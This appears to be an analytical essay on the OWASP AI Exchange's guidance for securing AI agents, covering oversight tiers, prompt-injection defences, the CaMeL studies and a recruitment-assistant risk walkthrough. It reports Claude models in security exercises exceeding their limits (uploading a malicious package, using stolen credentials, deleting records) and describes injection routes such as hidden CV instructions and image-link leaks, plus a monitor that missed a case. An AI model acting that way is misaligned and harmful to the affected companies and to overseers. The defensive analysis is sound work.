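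An agent can also do harm within its permissions. OWASP says authorisation rules "define what is permitted, not what is wise". Ma and colleagues describe a test task in which an agent must pay the bill in a certain file. The agent needs permission to make payments, and has to take the amount and the payee from the file. If an attacker has changed the account number, the payment looks like the one the user asked for. A list of approved payees would catch this, but would also block the first payment to any new supplier.

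### Checking what the model does

OVERSIGHT means checking a system's behaviour and stepping in when something looks wrong. The automated part can be a simple rule, such as one that keeps a car's boot shut while the car is moving, even if the driver seems to ask for it to be opened. For high-impact actions, OWASP recommends a dry run that shows what would change, after which a second model from a different family checks whether the change matches what the user wanted.

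Some actions also need human involvement. OWASP advises teams to sort an agent's actions into four tiers before deployment. The examples in this table are illustrative and assume an email assistant with more permissions than the read-only one.

| Tier | Human involvement | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | None | Summarising a message |
| Soft confirmation | The user gets a notice and can cancel | Moving a newsletter to another folder |
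| Hard confirmation | The user must approve, with the context in view | Sending a reply outside the company |
| Mandatory human initiation | The agent can't start until a person triggers it | Deleting a whole mailbox |

Software outside the agent enforces the approvals. For high-risk actions, each approval covers one exact action for a limited time, and the system rejects the action if any detail changes. OWASP also describes a "staged commit", in which the agent writes a draft and a person sends it from the ordinary mail program. That person reviews the real message instead of the agent's description of it, which may be wrong if someone has manipulated the agent. The method works only if the agent can't edit the draft after the review.

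Operators also need a kill switch that can stop the agent at any point and that the agent can't disable. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so OWASP recommends a way to return the system to an earlier state.

The main objection to human approval is approval fatigue. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and nearly all are harmless, the reviewer will soon click through them without reading. OWASP acknowledges this and recommends that teams tier actions by risk, batch the minor ones and save individual approvals for the serious ones. If only ten of the 200 are serious, the reviewer can spend several minutes on each. OWASP also suggests watching for sessions in which a reviewer approves far more than usual.

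This is a reasonable reply, but the protection then depends on who assigns the tiers and how well they do it. Attackers will look for harmful actions in the lower tiers. OWASP warns that teams under time pressure may start approving "low-risk" changes automatically and later let serious ones through the same way. OWASP gives no measurements of how much tiering helps.

### Seven layers against prompt injection

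MODEL ALIGNMENT is meant to limit the same harms by shaping the model's own behavior through training and system prompts. In the email assistant example, alignment makes the assistant less likely to obey a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox. LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE makes the attempt fail, because the assistant can't send email. OVERSIGHT detects the attempt and alerts someone.

Alignment has an advantage over external rules because training can convey distinctions that nobody could write down in full. But it is probabilistic, so a model may refuse an instruction in one wording and follow it in another. OWASP therefore says that teams must combine alignment with external controls that behave the same way every time for high-risk uses. The line between prevention and detection is less clear, since a required approval belongs to OVERSIGHT even though it stops an action before it happens.

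OWASP arranges these controls in seven layers and gives the weakness of each.

| Layer | What it does | Weakness according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model alignment | Trains and instructs the model to resist manipulation | Models remain easy to mislead |
| 2. Prompt injection I/O handling | Filters and detects suspicious input and output | Attackers keep finding ways around it, and it raises false alarms |
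| 3. Human oversight | Has a person approve selected critical actions | It is slow and costly, and people tire of approving |
| 4. Automated oversight | Stops the agent or raises an alert when it acts suspiciously | It reacts only after the behaviour appears |
| 5. User-based least privilege | Gives the agent the rights of the user it serves | Users often have far more rights than the agent needs |
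| 6. Intent-based least privilege | Gives the agent only the rights for its task | The task isn't always known in advance |
| 7. Just-in-time authorisation | Gives each agent only the rights it needs at that moment | None listed |

Just-in-time authorisation has a weakness too. OWASP acknowledges elsewhere that an organisation's existing access management may not support such narrow, short-lived permissions.

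OWASP considers no layer sufficient alone and recommends combining all seven. The combination helps less if the layers fail for the same reasons. If alignment and a filter each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only when their failures are independent. An attacker who tests against the whole system will look for wording that gets past both, so the real figure is probably higher. Permissions complement them better, because the system can't take an action it lacks permission for, however the attacker phrases the request.

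### Testing the argument: CaMeL

CaMeL, which OWASP mentions in one line under OVERSIGHT, is an attempt to build this kind of protection into an agent's design. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two models:

- A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that sets out which tools the agent will use and when.
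- A quarantined model reads the untrusted data, for example to summarise a document, but has no tools.

Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a policy. Instructions hidden in a document may distort the summary, but they can't add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well CaMeL works when several agents cooperate. They adapted the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks in areas such as email and banking, by dividing the tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. Using CaMeL on each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

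The remaining failures all happened because one agent passed untrusted text to another that treated it as trusted, so the system was insecure even though each agent was secure by itself. In a demonstration, the researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator never showed the database text to its own privileged model, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

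Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. With this version, no attack succeeded on any model.

These averages can mislead because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL, with attack success rates of 36.1% and 24.6%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without it, although the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed. They also ran CaMeL without security policies, so the results mainly show that attackers couldn't change the agents' sequence of actions. An attacker who alters the account number in a bill doesn't need to change that sequence.

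The protection lowers the rate at which agents complete tasks, because the privileged model must write its program before anyone knows what the data will look like. On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the two-channel version lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

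Shumailov also worked on the multi-agent study, so results from another group are useful. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Progent, a simpler defence that restricts which tools an agent may call, reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%. Two of the filters protected that model less well and reduced the agent's usefulness by a quarter to a half. Restricting tools is probably the best place for many organisations to start.

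### Testing the argument: the Anthropic incidents

Models can also do serious damage when nobody has manipulated them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each exercise gave a model a fictional target and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment gave it access.

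Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the situation was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The evaluation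 group METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

The incidents support OWASP's advice to enforce limits outside the model. The prompts described a restriction that nothing enforced, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. But isolation is itself an outside control, and it failed without anyone noticing. Outside controls are more dependable than a model only if someone checks that they work. Automatically trying to reach a public website before each run would probably have exposed the open connection.

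Detection also came late. Anthropic reported three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 past runs. The fourth dated from January and came to light in August. The runs in these incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for live OVERSIGHT to have stopped them.

When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor failed for the same reason, so counting them as two independent layers would have overstated the protection.

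Isolation doesn't help when the task requires a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. Preventing that would have required narrower permissions, such as a list of systems the model could contact, or a monitor that could stop the model.

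## How an organisation chooses its controls

The Exchange describes more controls than any one organisation needs, and several of them only make sense for a company that trains its own models. OWASP tells organisations to choose by analysing the risks of each system. The analysis is part of a five-step programme called GUARD:

1. Govern: list the organisation's uses of AI and assign responsibility for them.
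2. Understand: work out which threats apply to each use, and teach engineers and security staff about them.
3. Adapt: extend existing threat modelling, testing, supplier checks and development practices to AI.
4. Reduce: limit sensitive data and what models can do.
5. Demonstrate: collect evidence that the safeguards work.

The risk analysis starts in the second step because it needs the inventory from the first. EXIN's *GUARD* warns that if organisations begin by buying tools, they end up protecting the systems that were easiest to find instead of the riskiest. EXIN sells a certification in the subject, but the warning is reasonable. For a bare minimum, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests starting with an inventory and a risk analysis.

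The fourth step is partly independent of the analysis, because OWASP wants every organisation to limit the damage a model can do.

### The ten steps

The risk analysis itself has ten steps:

1. Identify risks, using a decision tree of questions about the system.
2. Evaluate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do.
3. Choose a treatment: mitigate the risk with controls, transfer it to someone else, avoid it by changing the plan, or accept it.
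4. Communicate and monitor, with a register that gives each risk an owner and a status.
5. Arrange responsibility for each threat among the organisations involved.
6. Verify that the other organisations do their part, for instance through audits.
7. Select controls for the threats that remain.
8. Accept the residual risk, which is whatever remains once those controls are in place.
9. Manage the controls through monitoring, documentation and incident response.
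10. Repeat the analysis as threats and incidents change the picture.

The first four steps are the usual cycle of risk management, as in the international standard ISO 31000. Steps 5 to 8 mostly cover what "mitigate" in step 3 involves. In practice a team will go back and forth between the steps, because it can't sensibly decide to mitigate a risk before it knows who can do so.

### A recruitment assistant in the decision tree

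Suppose a company builds an assistant for its recruiters on a ready-made language model that a supplier trained and hosts. Applicants upload CVs through a public web form. The assistant reads the CVs, retrieves internal documents such as salary bands and old interview notes, and shows recruiters a ranking in their browser. It can also write and send emails to applicants without anyone's approval. Only recruiters can type requests to it.

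These are the questions in OWASP's August 2026 decision tree, with the answers for this system.

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative AI? | Yes | Direct and indirect prompt injection apply |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The supplier | Supply-chain model poisoning applies; poisoning in the company's own environment drops out |
| Does the system add data to the model's input? | Yes, documents and a system prompt | Manipulation and direct leaks of augmentation data apply |
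| Who runs the model? | The supplier | Runtime model poisoning falls to the supplier |
| Does the model do a classification task? | In effect, yes | Evasion applies |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, it sends email | The threats above can do more harm |
| Can an action send data to an attacker, and is sensitive data within reach? | Yes to both | The "lethal trifecta" is present |
| Does the company train the model on sensitive data? | No | Leaks of training data drop out |
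| Could added data leak in the same ways? | Yes | Disclosure in output applies to the retrieved documents |
| Does the company train a model that is valuable or open to evasion? | No | Model theft drops out |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes, it contains CVs | Input data leak applies |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Conventional injection through output applies |
| None (OWASP says always to include this threat) | | AI resource exhaustion applies |

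Seven of the 18 rows in the periodic table do not apply to the company, and all seven concern the training data or the model itself. For example, it would gain nothing from adversarial training because it has no model to train.

Some of the answers in the table need more thought. Ranking isn't strictly classification, but if the company invites the top ten candidates, the model has in effect sorted everyone into two classes. Direct prompt injection applies in theory, but the attacker would have to be a recruiter. The company first checks whether the supplier's own tests show enough resistance for this use. Indirect prompt injection is far more serious because every applicant can attempt it.

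The company can rule out model theft because it has no model of its own. But anyone can buy access to the same supplier's model, so attackers can still test a CV on it before submitting it.

The tree also excludes the threat of leaking source code and configuration, because it includes that threat only for companies that train a model. A different question covers the assistant's system prompt, which the tree treats as augmentation data and which contains ranking criteria that applicants would want to read.

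OWASP adds questions for systems that retrieve documents, and several would change this design. One is whether retrieval enforces the access rights on the original documents. If it doesn't, a junior recruiter could see notes from the search for a new finance director. Another is whether deleting a document also removes its copies. When the company deletes a rejected applicant's CV, copies may remain retrievable from the search index. A third is what happens when a permission check fails. If the assistant continues without the check, attackers have a reason to make it fail.

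### What to ask the host

Some threats now belong to the supplier and others to both parties. OWASP recommends recording this for each component, since the search index may depend on a different supplier from the language model. A hosted model also has to read its input in unencrypted form, so the CVs leave the company readable. OWASP suggests four questions for the host:

- Where does the model run? A "private instance" may mean only a private connection to a model that runs on the supplier's own machines.
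- How long does the supplier keep data? A court can order it to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in the United States.
- What does the supplier log and monitor, and do people or algorithms look at it? Some suppliers let customers opt out, but only under certain licences.
- Does the supplier train on the input? OWASP thinks this is rare, and argues that secret training would come to light "because there are ways to tell". It doesn't explain what they are, and a clause in the contract would be a better safeguard.

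Suppliers are often reluctant to describe their security measures, which makes step 6 hard to carry out. If a supplier won't answer, the company can accept the risk, choose another supplier or add its own protection, such as removing names, photographs and addresses from the CVs before sending them.

If the company hosted a smaller model itself, the CVs would stay in-house, but OWASP expects such a model to perform worse. The company would also become responsible for preventing runtime model poisoning, and it may not protect its servers as well as the supplier does. If it abandons the project, recruiters may start pasting CVs into a free chatbot. OWASP recommends countering such "shadow AI" by giving staff a good approved alternative.

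### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a language model:

- Data that the attacker can influence reaches the model.
- The model, or an agent connected to it, has access to sensitive data.
- The system can send data to the attacker.

The recruitment assistant meets all three. An applicant could add a line to a CV in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to include the salary bands and the notes on other candidates in its reply. The assistant reads the line, retrieves the documents and emails them. A list of approved recipients wouldn't help, because the attacker is a real applicant whom the assistant has good reason to email.

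Now suppose the company removes the email function. OWASP says that an injection threat "remains theoretical" if data leaks are the only concern and the system can't send data to an attacker. The assistant now appears to meet both conditions, in which case the company doesn't have to treat the risk.

Even if a recruitment system can't trigger any action, it can still leak data through the links it displays. Recruiters view its output in a browser, and a manipulated model could leak a salary figure through an image link. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* also includes ordinary links, although those work only if the recruiter clicks. OWASP reaches the same conclusion about displayed links in its advice on document retrieval.

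The wording of the tree makes this leak easy to miss. The question about sending data covers only models that trigger actions, and the warning about images and links is in a note below it. The later question about text output leads to the right threat, but its example is malicious JavaScript. A team that answers "no" to the first question and moves on could fail to prevent the leak.

Data can leave in other ways. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, a cloud model may call outside services to process a document, which spreads the contents further. The assistant might also save summaries of CVs that another agent reads later. A hidden instruction could remain in a summary and take effect in a system that does send email.

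The company can close the browser route by showing the output as plain text, with no images or clickable links. Even if it closes every route, a CV can still contain an instruction to rank the applicant first. The exception for theoretical threats covers only systems where leaks are the sole concern, and a recruitment system must also rank applicants fairly.

### Motive and likelihood

OWASP judges how likely manipulation is by considering what an attacker would gain. Spammers profit when a message gets through a filter, and they can choose every word of it, so evasion is a real threat to spam filters. A patient who submits a photograph for a skin diagnosis wants the right answer and has little control over the picture, so evasion is unlikely, even though the same kind of attack would work on the model. However, OWASP notes that a patient might paint on a rash to claim compensation from a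 restaurant.

The recruitment assistant is much closer to the spam filter. Applicants want a high ranking and write their own CVs. Some already copy keywords from the job advertisement, and the line between self-promotion and evasion isn't obvious. The company needs to draw that line before it sets up a filter, or it will reject people for following ordinary career advice.

OWASP lists seven factors for judging a risk's likelihood: the attacker's motive, their access, their capabilities and budget, their risk of getting caught, the number of potential attackers, the system's susceptibility, and data on past incidents. It provides no numerical scale for these factors and no rule for combining them. The organisation places each risk on a heat map of likelihood and impact, and starts with those that are high on both.

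This leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a share $a$ of them hide instructions in their CVs, and each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^{1000a}$$

Suppose $s$ is 5%. If 1% of applicants try it, there are ten attempts and $P$ is about 40%. If only 0.1% try it, there is one attempt and $P$ is 5%. Two sensible analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten on the share of dishonest applicants, and they would then put the same risk in different parts of the heat map.

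A numerical scale would show where the analysts disagree, though it wouldn't supply the missing data. OWASP takes several of its factors from FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for expressing risk in numbers, so a company that wants figures can use FAIR.

### From threats to controls

For each remaining threat, the team looks up the controls in OWASP's periodic table. The table below is based on its April 2026 version. "Usage controls" means MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT and MODEL ACCESS CONTROL. The first five threats also call for limiting unwanted behaviour.

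| Threat | Who deals with it | Specific controls |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Mainly the company | PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, INPUT SEGREGATION |
| Direct prompt injection | Both | Usage controls, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, MODEL ALIGNMENT |
| Evasion | Mainly the company | Usage controls, four controls on input, three that change the model |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | The supplier, with checks by the company | SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE, MODEL ENSEMBLE |
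| Runtime model poisoning | The supplier | RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY, RUNTIME MODEL IO INTEGRITY |
| Disclosure in output | The company | DATA MINIMIZE, SHORT RETAIN, usage controls, SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING |
| Input data leak | Both | MODEL INPUT CONFIDENTIALITY |
| Conventional injection through output | The company | ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT |
| AI resource exhaustion | Both | Usage controls, DOS INPUT VALIDATION, LIMIT RESOURCES |
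| Manipulation or leak of augmentation data | The company | AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY, AUGMENTATION DATA CONFIDENTIALITY (no row in the periodic table) |

The three evasion controls that change the model are out of reach, because only the supplier can retrain it.

The list is still long, so in step 7 OWASP tells the team to weigh each control's cost against its effect and the size of the risk, and to start with cheap measures against the worst threats. For this assistant, a good first measure is to stop the model from writing emails. The model could instead choose an invitation, a rejection or a request for documents, and ordinary software would fill in the name and vacancy. A manipulated model could then still send the wrong email but not a salary table.

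Displaying the output as plain text also takes little effort, as does limiting retrieval to documents about the current vacancy. Having recruiters read CVs that the model ranked low takes more work, but it protects the ranking itself, which the other measures don't. The team can add filters for hidden instructions later and will then have to tune them. OWASP recommends testing the settings in a simulation and adjusting them based on experience from live use.

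### Transferring and accepting risk

OWASP mistakenly includes two machine learning techniques when it says that organisations typically shift risk to a third party through "transfer learning, federated learning, insurance or outsourcing". Insurance shifts risk because the insurer pays for some of the loss. Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one task to another, and federated learning only changes where the training data stays, so neither makes anyone else liable.

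Federated learning can reduce the risk of a data leak, so it belongs under mitigation, and the periodic table lists it as a control. Transfer learning may add a risk, since the original model could be poisoned. Outsourcing moves work to a supplier, but OWASP says that "supplier boundaries do not remove accountability". The Exchange's section on copyright gives better examples of risk transfer, such as warranties and indemnities, under which a supplier agrees to cover certain losses.

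Under OWASP's stopping rule, a system is "sufficiently secure" when the organisation can transfer, avoid or accept every risk it has identified, with or without controls. A company willing to accept a lot of risk can therefore call a weak system secure. The rule also leaves out any risk the team failed to notice, such as the image link.

A further problem with the recruitment assistant is that the company accepts risks on behalf of other people. If interview notes leak, the applicants suffer most, and they had no part in the decision. The law sets some limits on this. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, and data protection law covers the CVs however much risk the company is willing to accept. OWASP also tells organisations to document their risk assessment, their choice of controls and their reasons, so an auditor can at least see what the company accepted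 and why.

Letting each organisation decide which risks to accept is standard practice in security management, and it's hard to see how a guide for both hospitals and travel agencies could set one threshold. But "sufficiently secure" then means that the company's management has decided the risk is acceptable, and a customer or applicant shouldn't read it as a measurement.

### Context or checklist

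The main argument against the alternative, a fixed checklist for every system, is that it wastes effort. The OWASP guide mentions "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter". In the recruitment example, a checklist that covered the whole periodic table would include seven rows that don't concern the company, while the most useful measure, replacing free-text emails with templates, depends on the details of this one system. MITRE's SAFE-AI framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends choosing controls that match the level of risk.

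Checklists have advantages, though. Two people who apply the same one should get similar results, and an inexperienced team is less likely to skip an item than to misjudge a question. For example, a simple rule against displaying images from model output would have caught the image link.

An organisation can also combine the two approaches. The Exchange itself includes some fixed items, such as the governance controls and protection against resource exhaustion. A company could use the decision tree to find its threats, then check the finished system against AISVS, OWASP's list of verifiable requirements. For most organisations this is probably better than either approach alone, because the tree removes irrelevant work and the checklist covers some of what the tree omits.

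### Evidence of use

There is some evidence that people use the Exchange. Its website quotes a security engineer at Lenovo, who calls it "a vital anchor" for mapping attack surfaces and developing tests, and a director at Dutch Railways, who praises its context-aware approach. The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines* refer readers to it for advice on model theft. The Exchange's *AI Security References* lists an EXIN professional certification that builds on the Exchange and has a scenario-based exam.

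None of these sources is fully independent, because OWASP selected the testimonials, SANS is a formal partner and EXIN sells the exam. Outside commentary is favourable but includes no testing. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the Exchange "an incredible resource" and describes its contents. In an article on the Exchange, the security vendor Snyk recommends starting a project with the decision tree, but doesn't report how well that worked.

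Web and news searches found no independent evaluation of the method from 2025 or 2026, but they may have missed an academic paper. A basic test would need relatively few resources. Researchers could give several teams the same system description, have half of them use the decision tree, and compare how many real threats each team found and how much the teams agreed.
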